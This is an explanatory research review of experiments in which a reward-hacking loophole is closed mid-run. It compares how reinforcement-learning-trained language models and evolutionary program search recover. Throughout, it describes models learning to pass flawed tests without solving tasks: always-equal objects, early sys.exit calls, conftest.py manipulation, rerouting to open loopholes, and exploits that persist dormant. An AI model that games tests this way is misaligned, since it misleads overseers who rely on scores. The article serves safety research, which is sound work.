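# Evaluator-patch recovery experiments: how evolutionary search and reinforcement learning respond when an exploited loophole is closed

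## What does an evaluator-patch recovery experiment test?

An evaluator-patch recovery experiment tests how an automatic optimizer behaves after someone fixes a flaw in the scoring system that it has learned to exploit. The optimizer may be a reinforcement learning run that trains a language model or an evolutionary search that evolves computer programs. The experimenter lets the optimizer find the flaw, fixes it mid-run without restarting, and measures whether and how fast the optimizer returns to the intended task. These experiments are part of the study of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing the intended work.

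*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind on reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, an open-weight coding model, on programming-contest problems and rewarded each program by the fraction of automatic tests it passed. The test software had three weaknesses. A program could return an object that reports itself equal to anything, so that every check of its answer passed; call `sys.exit` to stop before the tests finished; or exploit `conftest.py`, a configuration file that the test software loads. The model got better at solving the problems for about a hundred steps, then got better at passing the tests without solving the problems. By the end of training, its pass rate was 0.86 on the flawed tests, but its pass rate on a complete set of tests had fallen from a peak of 0.49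 to 0.12.

Near step 180, 40% of attempts passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. The researchers then copied the model and continued training each copy with a different reward, without telling the copies about any change. One copy trained on the complete tests, and its cheating rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps. For three other copies, the researchers fixed two of the three weaknesses, and those copies kept cheating through the third.

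An *evaluator* is any set of tests, reward function or judge whose score drives an optimizer. In this run it is the flawed test software. The complete tests are the *gold evaluator*, which is stricter, measures the intended task and normally stays hidden from the optimizer. A *loophole* is a flaw in the evaluator that gives a high score to work that fails the intended task, and an *exploit* is behaviour or code that uses one. The always-equal object is an exploit, and the loophole it uses is that the tests rely on the submitted program's own definition of equality. A *patch* is a change to the evaluator, made during a run, that stops a known exploit from scoring.

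*SimHack* (2026), a study of when hacking begins, uses a reward with a simple loophole. A program earns half a point for compiling and three more points for passing either the real tests or a weaker check. In one version, the weaker check runs only the examples printed in the problem statement, so a program that memorises those examples gets full marks. Removing the weaker check patches the evaluator. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, use the same idea to label individual answers. When the loophole is in the reward function, they rescore the answer without the loophole and count it as a hack if it loses its reward.

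The experiment needs a gold evaluator because you can't tell from the training scores alone whether the work is good. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) demonstrates this by applying three different assumptions about which accepted answers are actually correct to the same record of training scores. Correctness rises during training under two of the assumptions and eventually falls under the third.

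The experimenter can use both evaluators to compute the *hack rate*, the share of attempts that pass the training evaluator but fail the gold evaluator. The patch lowers this rate immediately, even if the optimizer has not changed, because its exploits no longer pass the training evaluator. The experimenter therefore has to keep scoring attempts with the old, flawed evaluator too, or count uses of the exploit directly. Beigi and colleagues must have done something similar. They count a hack when an attempt scores at least 0.8 on the flawed tests and below 0.1 on the complete ones, and no attempt could meet both conditions if both scores came from the complete tests.

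### Reinforcement learning and program search

A *gradient-trained policy* is a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its output, reinforcement learning adjusts towards higher-scoring outputs. The run above used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common method for language models. The model receives a problem and writes a group of G answers to it. Each complete attempt is a *rollout*. The evaluator gives every rollout a score R, and the algorithm compares that score with the group's average:

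advantage of rollout k = R_k − (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_G) / G

It then shifts the weights to make rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and moves on to the next batch of problems. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) uses this plain form, whereas standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's scores.

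If two of eight rollouts score 1 and the rest score 0, the average score is 0.25. The two that scored 1 get an advantage of +0.75, and the other six get −0.25. The calculation uses only the scores, so training reinforces an exploit just as it would a real solution. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) makes this point about coding environments.

After a patch, the same arithmetic penalizes the exploit, provided that the group contains a rollout that scores higher. Suppose a group has seven exploits and one honest solution. Before the patch, all eight score 1 and every advantage is zero. Afterwards, the honest rollout gets +0.875 and each exploit gets −0.125. But if all eight are exploits, they all score 0 after the patch, the advantages are still zero, and the group provides no learning signal. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar stall when scores were uniformly high. Under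 an evaluator that gave every rollout full marks, 137 of 150 training steps carried no learning signal.

A *selection process* works by keeping and varying the attempts that score best. Its best-known form for code is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, present as an evolutionary coding agent for scientific and algorithmic problems. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) sets out the loop that AlphaEvolve shares with OpenEvolve, an open-source system:

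1. The software picks one or more parent programs from a database.
2. It puts the parent's source code, the problem description and some instructions for improvement into a prompt.
3. A language model writes a changed version of the program.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and gives it a score.
5. The software stores the program and its score, and the program may become a parent in its turn.

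The loop repeats hundreds or thousands of times. The database is called the *archive*, and when it fills up, the software ranks the programs and deletes some of them, as *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes. In the basic version, the language model's weights never change, so anything learned during the run is stored in the archive as program text with scores. Those scores will be out of date after a patch unless someone recomputes them.

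These two categories overlap. An *evolution strategy* adds random noise to a model's weights to produce a population of slightly different models, scores each one, then moves the original weights by the average of the noise, weighted by score. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extended this method to models with billions of weights. The search resembles selection and needs no backpropagation, but it produces a set of weights. GRPO and program search differ both in how they search and in where they store what they find, so if one recovers faster from a patch, either difference could be the reason.

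### Disappearance, persistence and rerouting

Once the patch is in place, the exploit may disappear, persist or give way to another exploit.

Engineers hope for disappearance, in which attempts stop using the old exploit and success on the gold evaluator returns to normal. A more demanding condition is that if the experimenter reopens the loophole, the exploit comes back no faster than it arises in a comparable system that never learned it. A low hack rate alone proves little. When Beigi and colleagues gave one copy of their model random rewards, hack-like attempts settled at 4 to 7%, although those rewards carry no information about how to solve a programming problem.

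Persistence can be plain to see, as when attempts go on using a trick that has stopped paying, or when an archive goes on supplying parents that contain it. It can also be dormant. The behaviour looks clean, and only reopening the loophole shows that the exploit was still in store. Beigi and colleagues did this after 80 steps of training on the complete tests. Hacking had sunk to 3%, and it climbed back to 25% in 22 steps, against the 164 steps that the model had needed to reach sustained hacking at that level from its starting point. That contrast probably overstates how much of the exploit survived, because the reopened copy also had far more training of every other kind behind it. A copy that had trained only on complete tests before meeting the loophole would be a better baseline. (The return of an old exploit through a reopened loophole is a *rebound*. *Checking the Checkers* (2026),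 a review of faulty evaluators, uses the word differently, for hacking that fails at first, retreats and later succeeds.)

*Rerouting* is a move from a closed loophole to one that is still open. The training score recovers, the gold score stays low, and the kind of exploit changes. In the three copies where Beigi and colleagues left one weakness open, the exploit that still worked appeared in 49 to 61% of attempts after 60 steps and made up 85 to 91% of all hacks. The hacking rate in each copy was higher than at the moment of the repair, though the rate in the unrepaired run was also rising, towards about 65%. Anyone watching only the training score would have mistaken this for a recovery. For this reason, *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of evaluators for robot control, recommends scoring rollouts with both the training evaluator and a panel of evaluators that played no part in training.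 It also warns that a one-time correction stops holding after the next round of training, because training moves the policy towards the evaluator's remaining errors.

### Why the repair comes in the middle of a run

A mid-run patch tests whether an optimizer can recover after a loophole has shaped what it produces. Training on a sound evaluator from the start shows only how well the optimizer learns the task, because the exploit never raises the score. By the time of the patch, a model trained with reinforcement learning has shifted probability from legitimate solutions to the exploit. Legitimate solutions may then be too rare in a sampled group to give the algorithm much to reinforce. In program search, the archive may contain little except programs descended from the exploit.

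Even a few examples of hacking in a model's training data can affect its later behavior. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which six models first learned from worked examples, only 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. The other four hacked little or not at all.

Repairing the environment after a model has been trained is another kind of test. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tightened a set of tool-use tasks while keeping the models' weights fixed. The exploit rate fell by 5.7 percentage points (87.7% in relative terms), with no loss of task success. This shows how much a given model's exploit rate depends on opportunity, but not whether training on the tightened tasks would have removed the tendency to exploit or redirected it.

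Developers have to deal with faulty evaluators during training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model-based judge that inspected submissions after they had passed the tests and gave zero reward to those it classed as hacks. The developers also used other judges to keep checking for test gaps and grading failures. Instructions are a weak substitute for these repairs. In one set of results in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the original prompt produced reward hacking 80% of the time, and so did a prompt with the words "Please do not cheat".

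### Which kind of optimizer is easier to correct?

*Correctability* is how readily a system's behaviour returns to what its designers intended once they repair its evaluator. The comparison tests whether a selection process or a gradient-trained policy is more correctable, and there are plausible reasons to expect either result.

The case for selection is that people can read programs and delete them. When Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEvolve, it listed interpretability and debuggability among the advantages of human-readable code. For example, an audit in *AgenticEvolve* (2026) covered 90 evolutionary runs in which 120 failed evaluations had exposed the location of the evaluator's file, and found no program that referred to that location. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs with the source code, score and parentage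 of every program, so that others can rerun selected programs. With such a record, an engineer could rescore the archive after a patch, find the programs that depended on the loophole, and remove them and their descendants.

A deleted exploit may come back, though, because the language model that wrote it is unchanged and can write it again. Pelleriti and colleagues found that about 30% of the lines added during search were exact copies of lines the search had deleted earlier. Those were lines of ordinary code, so the figure shows how readily this kind of search restores deleted code, but it does not measure how often exploits return. Some systems also deliberately keep every program they evaluate. The one in *Discovering Effective Agent Memory Designs through Program Evolution* (2026) retains even inferior programs so that later proposals can revisit them.

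With gradient training, the argument goes, nobody has to find the exploit. Once the patch stops it from scoring, every group that contains both an exploit and a better response pushes the weights away from the exploit, whatever form it takes and wherever in the network it resides. The drop in hacking from 40% to 6% in 20 steps is consistent with this. The weakness is that engineers have no list of exploits to check afterwards. A model's written reasoning is an unreliable guide, since Wang and colleagues trained models whose explanations looked sound while their answers depended on a loophole. Beigi and colleagues also questioned their model directly about fixed examples of hacks, and its measured ability to recognise and explain them barely changed over the 20 steps in which its hacking fell.

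There is direct evidence of what reinforcement learning does after a mid-run repair, but much less evidence comparing it with evolutionary search. Liu and colleagues come closest, comparing reinforcement learning with a population search called EvoPrompt on an equal budget of rollouts. In their simulated regulations, each successful exploit becomes a new rule during the run, though their main text is less explicit about whether EvoPrompt receives the new rules as it goes. They also measure how many loopholes each method discovers, not how soon it returns to doing the task as intended. No published study appears to measure that recovery in both a selection process and a gradient-trained policy.

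## How quickly could each optimizer recover in principle?

A simple model gives a first estimate of how fast each optimizer could recover. Suppose every attempt shows either the intended behaviour or a single exploit, and let p be the share that show the intended behaviour. The optimizer has exploited the loophole long enough that p has fallen to 0.001. The patch then changes the scores so that the intended behaviour earns 1 and the exploit earns 0. We count the optimizer as recovered when p climbs back to 0.5.

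### Selection

Evolutionary game theory describes selection with the *replicator equation*, in which a behaviour's share grows in proportion to the share it already has and to the gap between its score and the average score. After the patch the average score is p, because a share p of the attempts earn 1 and the rest earn nothing. The intended behaviour beats that average by 1 − p, so

dp/dt = s p(1 − p)

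where s is the strength of selection, meaning how strongly a higher score translates into more copies. The equation is easier to solve if you follow the odds, p/(1 − p), because they grow at the constant rate s. They start at 1 to 999 and have to reach 1 to 1, which takes ln(999)/s, or about 6.9/s.

Search software usually works in generations. In a *binary tournament*, the software draws two members of the population at random and copies the one with the higher score into the next generation. After the patch, the copy is an exploit only if both members are exploits, so the exploit's share squares in every generation, falling from 0.999 to 0.999^(2^n) after n generations. The intended behaviour has 40% of the population after nine generations and 64% after ten. While the intended behaviour is rare, its share roughly doubles in each generation. If the software drew four members instead of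 two, that share would roughly quadruple, and recovery would take five generations instead of ten.

### Policy gradient

A language model computes a number called a *logit* for each possible next token, and the *softmax* function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. The two-behaviour model simplifies this to one logit for each behaviour. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the update for such a policy when it trains on exact gradients. Each logit changes by

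η × (probability of the behaviour) × (its score − the average score)

where η is the learning rate. The intended behaviour's logit rises by η p(1 − p). The exploit has probability 1 − p and scores p below the average, so its logit falls by the same amount, and the gap between the two widens at a rate of 2η p(1 − p). The softmax function converts a change in that gap into a change in p by multiplying it by p(1 − p) once more. The result is

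dp/dt = 2η p²(1 − p)²

and the climb from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 506/η.

The selection equation contains p(1 − p) once, and the policy-gradient equation contains it twice. A policy that rarely tries the intended behaviour gives it little credit, and the softmax function then turns that credit into a very small change in probability because the probability was already small. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), attribute the slow adaptation of policy gradients after a change of reward to this extra factor. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues, in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), call the condition saturation. A policy that has settled on one action before the environment suddenly changes needs many updates to leave it.

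GRPO, in its standard form, divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores. With scores of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), about 0.032 at p = 0.001, so the division makes the first updates about 32 times larger. The equation becomes

dp/dt = 2η (p(1 − p))^1.5

and recovery takes about 31.6/η. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same law for GRPO with a perfect grader. They move one logit where the model above moves two, so their times come out twice as long for the same η. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) supports the result from another direction. The simplest policy-gradient method maximises p itself, and GRPO maximises something close to arcsin(√p), which is much steeper near zero.

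The time to reach p = 0.5 depends on how rare the intended behaviour was at the patch:

| Intended share at the patch | Replicator selection | Binary tournaments | Plain policy gradient | Advantages divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2/s | 3 generations | 6.6/η | 2.7/η |
| 0.01 | 4.6/s | 7 generations | 54/η | 9.8/η |
| 0.001 | 6.9/s | 10 generations | 506/η | 31.6/η |
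| 0.0001 | 9.2/s | 13 generations | 5,009/η | 100/η |

The pattern follows from how long each doubling of p takes. Selection needs about 0.7/s per doubling while p is small, so the total time grows with the number of doublings, as log(1/p). Plain policy gradient needs about 1/(4ηp) to get from p to 2p. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and the first takes about as long as all the others together, so the total grows as 1/p. With the division by the standard deviation, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before, and the total grows as 1/√p.

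Experiments in simple settings support the 1/p law. In *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, Mei, Xiao and colleagues trained softmax policies to choose between a few actions with fixed rewards. The time to escape a bad starting point was inversely proportional to the initial probability of the best action. They also proved that, for any learning rate up to 1, some starting points cause a delay of at least this order. Larger learning rates did not work well as a remedy, even on these simple problems.

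The methods in the top row differ little. Recovery becomes slow only once intended solutions are rare. Beigi and colleagues' reinforcement learning run had a hack rate of 40% when the evaluator was repaired, so it may never have reached that point.

### What s and η leave open

Because s measures progress per generation and η measures it per update, the table does not show that selection is 73 times faster than plain policy gradient at p = 0.001. A generation might require 100 evaluations and an update several thousand, or the other way round. Both quantities also depend on engineering choices, such as tournament size. With η = 0.4, the value Mei and colleagues use in their study of convergence rates, 506/η is about 1,270 updates. But engineers can't read the effective η of a large language model off its configuration file, because it depends on the network and the optimizer as well as the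 nominal learning rate.

Gradient training can also avoid the slow law by using a *natural gradient*, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's probabilities rather than the underlying parameters. In the two-behaviour model, this removes the extra factor and gives back the replicator equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) notes the same relationship for a policy that mixes several fixed behaviours. Hennes and colleagues made the idea into a practical algorithm by changing one line of the usual update so that the gradient bypasses the softmax function.

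Their experiments resemble a mid-run patch because they change the reward and let the same policy keep learning. In one, the learner earns a point for matching an opponent's coin and loses one otherwise. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. When the learner also had a third option that always loses, the policy-gradient learner fell behind the best fixed choice by an amount proportional to the length of the game, while a learner equivalent to replicator dynamics fell behind by a constant amount. The researchers also trained small neural networks on three card games, reversing the rewards every 330,000 iterations. The replicator-style update converged faster in all three.

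That advantage has a drawback when the learner has to sample its actions. The replicator-style update gives rare actions as much weight as common ones, so when the policy samples a behaviour with probability 0.001, the update must multiply its contribution by 1,000. *Interpolating Between Softmax Policy Gradient and Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Morrill, Bowling and colleagues, 2022) shows that this correction cancels out in the ordinary softmax update but remains in the replicator-style one, which therefore has higher variance. Replicator dynamics can also be slow to adapt in some settings. In *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025), two replicator-based methods slowed down markedly after the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors changed, while a different evolutionary rule adjusted quickly.

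Starting both optimizers at p = 0.001 also favours selection. Suppose that before the patch the exploit scored 1 and the intended behaviour scored 0. The patch then makes the replicator equation and both policy-gradient equations run backwards, so each optimizer takes as long to return as it took to leave. Selection both loses and regains its intended variants faster than policy gradient does. If an experimenter lets both systems exploit the loophole for the same number of evaluations, starting from p = 0.5, these equations predict the same recovery time for both, whatever the values of s and η. If the experimenter instead patches both systems at the same hack rate, the predicted recovery times differ.

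Tournament selection does worse than the equations predict. While the exploit wins tournaments, an intended variant is copied only if both members drawn are intended, so the intended share p is squared each generation. It falls from 0.5 to below 0.001 in four generations, but takes ten to recover after the loophole is closed.

### Groups and populations without a survivor

The equations treat p as a smooth quantity, but both optimizers work from samples. At p = 0.001, a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one intended solution only 1.6% of the time. In the other groups, every rollout scores zero, so the rewards provide no learning signal. If training includes a *KL penalty*, which discourages drift from a reference model, only that penalty still affects the update from those groups, as *ExTra* (2026) points out.

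*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had either solved in all 512 attempts or failed in all 512. The advantages vanished, and the KL penalty dominated the updates. In a patch experiment, the penalty could help or hurt recovery, depending on the reference model. An original model that still solved problems without exploits would pull the policy towards intended solutions, while a recent checkpoint that relied on exploits would keep the policy close to its current behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) proves that, under mild assumptions, GRPO's success rate converges to a value above the reference model's. This is reassuring about where training ends up, but it does not establish how long a saturated policy takes to get there.

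All-zero groups slow recovery but don't necessarily stop it. At p = 0.001, a batch of 64 groups of 16 rollouts contains an intended solution about 64% of the time. But small groups also remove most of the benefit of dividing by the standard deviation. A success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of at most √15, about 3.9, which happens when it is the only success. The GRPO equation above assumes very large groups, in which a success at p = 0.001 would get an advantage of about 32. When the update is averaged over all possible groups of 16, recovery takes about 130/η instead of 31.6/η, and the time again grows as 1/p when p is well below 1/16.

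Several methods try to avoid wasting computation on uniform groups. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards them and samples other problems until the batch is full. *Selective Rollout* (2026) points out that this happens after the model has generated the rollouts, so it doesn't save the computation spent on them. At p = 0.001, the model would generate about 63 groups, or 1,000 rollouts, for each usable group. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes two other approaches. GRESO uses past rewards to predict which problems will be uninformative and skips them, while RL-ZVP builds a learning signal from the model's uncertainty about each token. GRESO could be a poor choice after a patch. If every rollout on a problem used the exploit before the patch, they all received full reward, and GRESO might keep skipping the problem because of that history.

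*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) compared two versions of GRPO at a series of checkpoints and found a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems with no correct rollout and relative performance. A weak model also gets every rollout wrong on more problems, so the correlation can't establish that the missing gradients on those problems caused the poor performance.

Evolutionary search has a similar problem, since a population of 100 drawn at p = 0.001 contains an intended variant only 9.5% of the time. Even when one survives, it can still be lost. Under binary tournaments, a single survivor gets two copies on average in the next generation, but it has a 13% chance of getting none, and its line dies out about one time in five. Software that always keeps its best-scoring member removes that risk. A large archive also helps, if the software has not discarded the intended programs for scoring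 badly under the old evaluator. An archive of 5,000 programs with the same share of intended ones has a 99.3% chance of containing at least one.

If no intended variant survives, every member of the population scores zero and selection has nothing to favor. Recovery then requires a mutation that produces an intended variant or an engineer who puts one back, for example by restoring the program that started the search. If each new program has a probability μ of being an intended variant, the average wait is 1/μ programs. The wait could be short in LLM-guided search, where mutations are rewrites by a language model that may already be able to solve the problem, but it could be long if the prompt keeps showing the model exploits to improve on.

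Dang, Jansen and Lehre (2016), in *Populations can be essential in tracking dynamic optima*, proved conditions under which a population can follow a moving target. In their example, candidates are strings of bits that score 1 within a certain distance of a target string and 0 otherwise, and the target jumps from time to time. A search that keeps only one string eventually loses the target and then spends almost all its time away from it, because all strings outside the target region score 0 and the search moves at random. A sufficiently large population keeps up if mutation turns a currently optimal string into one that is optimal after the jump with at least some fixed probability ρ, and if selection is strong enough to make up for the mutations that miss. For binary tournaments, the second condition is that ρ is greater than one half.

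This is good evidence that variety within a population can matter after the evaluator changes. But the theorem assumes that the population starts inside the target region and that mutation can easily reach the new region after each jump. After a long period of exploitation, most programs may need a complete rewrite to solve the task without the loophole, and ρ could be far below one half.

Preventing p from falling so low may be easier than speeding up its return. An *entropy bonus* rewards a policy for varied choices. Mei and colleagues prove that softmax policy gradient with such a bonus converges exponentially fast, although to a slightly biased policy. The rate depends on the probability of the rarest action. In the two-behaviour model, a bonus of weight τ keeps the intended share from falling below 1/(1 + e^(1/τ)) when the exploit's lead is 1 point. With τ = 1/3, that floor is 4.7%.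 From that floor, plain policy gradient would recover in about 13/η, even if the engineer removed the bonus when patching the evaluator.

### Partial patches, other exploits and shared weights

The model assumes that the patch catches every use of the exploit. Rad and colleagues analyse imperfect graders using J, the rate at which a grader passes good answers minus the rate at which it passes bad ones. In their analysis, training improves accuracy if J is positive and reduces it if J is negative. They observed both outcomes when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial grading errors. A patch that makes J positive should therefore eventually lead to recovery, even if some exploits still pass.

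Recovery may take much longer if the patch is incomplete, though. Suppose the patched evaluator still passes 20% of exploits, so that J is 0.8. The recovery time for selection rises only from 6.9/s to 8.6/s, but for reinforcement learning with advantages divided by their standard deviation, it rises from 31.6/η to about 256/η. After a complete patch, a saturated policy's scores are almost uniform, so their standard deviation is small and dividing by it magnifies a rare success. This magnification disappears when some exploits still pass, because they keep the scores spread out.

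A third behaviour, moving to another exploit before the intended solution, has a larger effect. In a three-action example from Mei and colleagues, the actions have rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose these are the intended solution, a second exploit that is still open and the exploit just patched. With starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%, softmax policy gradient first moved towards the second action and took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. With the 1% and 5% swapped, the policy was already close to the best action after 100 updates. From the original starting probabilities, replicator selection would also favour the second exploit first. That exploit would reach about 68% of the population, and the intended behaviour would match its share after about 16/s.

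If the second exploit scores exactly as well as the intended solution, neither optimizer favours the intended solution. Replicator selection leaves the odds between them at 1 to 5. Policy gradient does worse because, when two behaviours are equally successful and some attempts still fail, it raises the logit of the more common one faster. Rad and colleagues find the same winner-take-all tendency in GRPO when several behaviours are correct. This tendency could also make intended solutions scarce before a patch, even when the exploit scores no better.

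Partial credit could also keep a policy stuck on a patched exploit. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) shows that a dominant but inferior action can become more entrenched when even worse actions exist, because they lower the average score and so leave the dominant action above it. The reward in *SimHack*, which gives half a point to any program that compiles, could have this effect. A patched exploit that still compiles would score above the average whenever enough other programs failed to compile.

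Mei and Osband propose a modified gradient that suppresses the contribution of below-average actions, and they prove an escape bound that depends on the logarithm of the initial odds. However, the bound also divides by the total probability of all the other actions, which is just p in the two-behaviour model. By direct calculation, the modification leaves the early growth of p in this model almost unchanged, because it addresses the problem of worse actions rather than the rarity of good ones.

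The model also treats each problem separately, whereas a neural network uses the same weights for all of them. Sharing weights could make recovery much faster than the table suggests. An average p of 0.001 might mean that 1% of the problems have an intended share of 0.1 and the rest have none. On that 1%, about four in five groups of 16 would contain an intended solution, and plain policy gradient would recover in 6.6/η. If what the network learned there carried over to the other problems, recovery on them would not depend on first sampling an intended solution to each one by chance. Shared weights can also hurt, because an update that helps on one problem can reduce performance on another. Mei and Osband construct an exact case in which this interference leaves their method stuck at an inferior policy, although the same method recovered faster than ordinary policy gradient in their image-classification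 experiments.

Recovery could be even slower on tasks with many steps. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) describes multi-step problems on which softmax policy gradient needs an exponential number of updates, even with exact gradients and a reasonable starting policy. These problems are a worst case, and there is no particular reason to think that coding environments resemble them. But they show that the 1/p law is not an upper limit on recovery time for an agent whose intended solution depends on a long series of correct decisions.

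## What happens when a loophole is closed during reinforcement learning?

Beigi and colleagues repaired the tests partway through their reinforcement learning run, and the result depended on how complete the repair was. They compared several repairs on copies of the same model, and in one case reopened the loopholes afterwards.

### What happened to each copy

The researchers copied the model near step 180 of its training on about 3,200 contest problems, when 40% of its attempts were hacks. The last column of the table gives a score for how well a copy could recognise and explain hacks about 70 steps later.

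| Evaluator after the copy | Hacking afterwards | Recognition score |
|---|---|---|
| Original flawed tests | Rose towards about 65% | 0.78 |
| Only the equality loophole left open | 61% of attempts used it after 60 steps | – |
| Only the configuration-file loophole left open | 54% of attempts used it after 60 steps | – |
| Only the early-exit loophole left open | 49% of attempts used it after 60 steps | – |
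| All three known loopholes closed | No rate in the text | 0.73 |
| Complete tests | 6% within 20 steps, later 3% | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 4–7% | About 0.15 |
| Complete tests for 80 steps, then the original flawed tests | Back to 25% in 22 steps | – |

The copy with all three loopholes closed is the closest match to an ordinary patch, in which an engineer blocks the known exploits and leaves the other tests alone. The paper's text gives a recognition score for that copy but no hack rate. The fall in hack rate from 40% to 6% comes from the copy trained on the complete tests. Those tests close the loopholes, but they also mark down honest solutions that handle too few cases, so the extra tests may account for some of the improvement. That copy did return to useful work, as the share of its attempts that passed both the flawed and the complete tests climbed back towards 49%.

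Closing two of the three loopholes did little to reduce hacking. The overall hack rates in those copies, including the few hacks of other kinds, were between 54% and 72%, about where the unrepaired run levelled off.

These copies may not have discovered anything new. All three loopholes had been open for 180 steps, so the model could already have been using the surviving exploit occasionally, and training would only have had to make it more common. The experiment shows rerouting between loopholes that were open from the start, but it doesn't measure how long a model would need to find an unfamiliar one after a patch had closed every loophole it had used.

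### Recognising an exploit and using it

To measure recognition, the researchers showed the model a problem with a finished solution and asked whether the solution was correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and whether there was a concrete way for it to pass such tests without solving the problem. The model saw no test results. Two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded each answer from 0 to 5. The recognition score is the share of known hacks for which all three answers earned at least 4. The two graders agreed 94% of the time on whether an answer earned at least 4, and their averaged grades matched human verdicts on 92% of the examples that people checked.

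In the original run, these abilities appeared well before sustained hacking. With a threshold of 0.25 for each ability, the model began to assess correctness at about step 27, to predict what the tests would accept at about step 47, and to explain exploits at about step 103. Sustained hacking, which the researchers define as a hack rate of at least 25% in two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

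The recognition score was 0.74 when the researchers copied the model, and training on the complete tests hardly changed it. Beigi and colleagues conclude that this training suppressed the use of exploits without removing the underlying capability. The data support that conclusion, but the capability is fairly ordinary. A good code reviewer could answer all three questions well without ever having cheated. The questions also hint strongly at the answers, since they mention limited tests and ask for a mechanism. And the grading instructions for the correctness question reward a clear, well-argued verdict, whether or not it is right. Training on the complete tests would not make a model worse at explaining why a trick works, so a stable score is weak evidence that the model is still inclined to use it.

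In other models, too, a higher recognition score did not always mean a higher hack rate. After training on the same flawed tests, Llama 3 8B Instruct and the base version of Qwen2.5 7B both had a hack rate of 48%, although their recognition scores were 0.82 and 0.62. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was low on both measures, with a recognition score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%. Some ability to recognise exploits may be necessary for frequent hacking, but other factors clearly affect how often a model hacks.

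The evidence that the ability contributes to hacking is stronger. The researchers compared the model's internal activations when its answers earned high and low grades, and used the difference to find a direction for each of the three abilities. Removing all three directions while the model worked cut its hack rate by 26 percentage points but lowered its coding accuracy without an evaluator only from 0.61 to 0.59. This also increased ordinary failures and reduced the number of honest solutions that passed only the flawed tests. So these directions seem to affect how the model responds to an evaluator in general, including its use of exploits.

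Unlike the other rewards, random scores lowered recognition to about 0.15, which the paper treats as the baseline for an honest model. Beigi and colleagues suggest that the ability decays unless the reward is consistent. There are at least two other possible explanations. If the training included a KL penalty, it could have pulled the copy back towards the original model, since random scores don't push in any particular direction. Or the noisy updates could have made the copy worse at answering questions in general. Measuring its ordinary coding ability would help decide between these explanations.

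Random scores reduced hacking nearly as much as the complete tests did, so the return of honest solutions is better evidence of recovery under the complete tests than the drop in hacking.

### How much the fast rebound proves

The rebound took 22 steps, compared with 164 originally, which Beigi and colleagues describe as a 7.5-fold acceleration. But the 164 steps include the time the model needed to discover the exploits. It went from explaining them at step 103 to sustained hacking in about 61 steps, and the rebound was 2.8 times faster than that.

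Another analysis in the paper allows a closer comparison. The researchers grouped 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and measured how much each group hacked 20 steps later. Checkpoints with a hack rate below 5% but a high recognition score were hacking 37% of the time by then. The copy with the reopened loopholes started from a similar position, with a hack rate of 3% and a score of just over 0.7, and reached 25% in 22 steps, which is slightly slower if anything. It therefore behaved much like a model that had learned about the exploits but not yet begun to use them often. Eighty steps of honest training seem to have returned it only to that stage.

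The remaining hacks, at 3%, may be enough to explain the rebound. The GRPO equation for two behaviours gives a rough check. With a learning rate that makes hacking fall from 40% to 6% in 20 steps, the equation predicts that hacking will climb from 3% to 25% in about 26 steps once exploits are rewarded again. If so, the rebound doesn't require a hidden store of exploits, because the model never fully stopped using them. The calculation overstates the advantage of hacking because it scores every other attempt as zero, although many honest solutions would pass the flawed tests. It also assumes that the remaining hacks were real exploits, but some may have been wrong answers that happened to pass weak tests. A useful follow-up would remove the recognition directions from the repaired copy before reopening the loopholes. If the rebound were just as fast, recognition would probably not be the cause.

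The recovery under the complete tests was also fairly easy, because honest solutions were still common. Closing the loophole later, when hacking had reached its eventual level of 65%, wouldn't have made much difference, since the same equation predicts a fall to 6% in about 26 steps. But it predicts more than 200 steps from a hack rate of 99.9%, so the 20-step recovery can't be generalized to all reinforcement learning.

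It is also unclear how repeatable the numbers are. The paper describes its main curves as averages over runs but doesn't give the number of runs or how often the researchers repeated each change of evaluator. The broad contrasts, such as 3% against 49 to 61%, are probably too large to be due to one random seed, but the difference between 22 and 26 steps could easily be.

### When honest solutions rarely succeed

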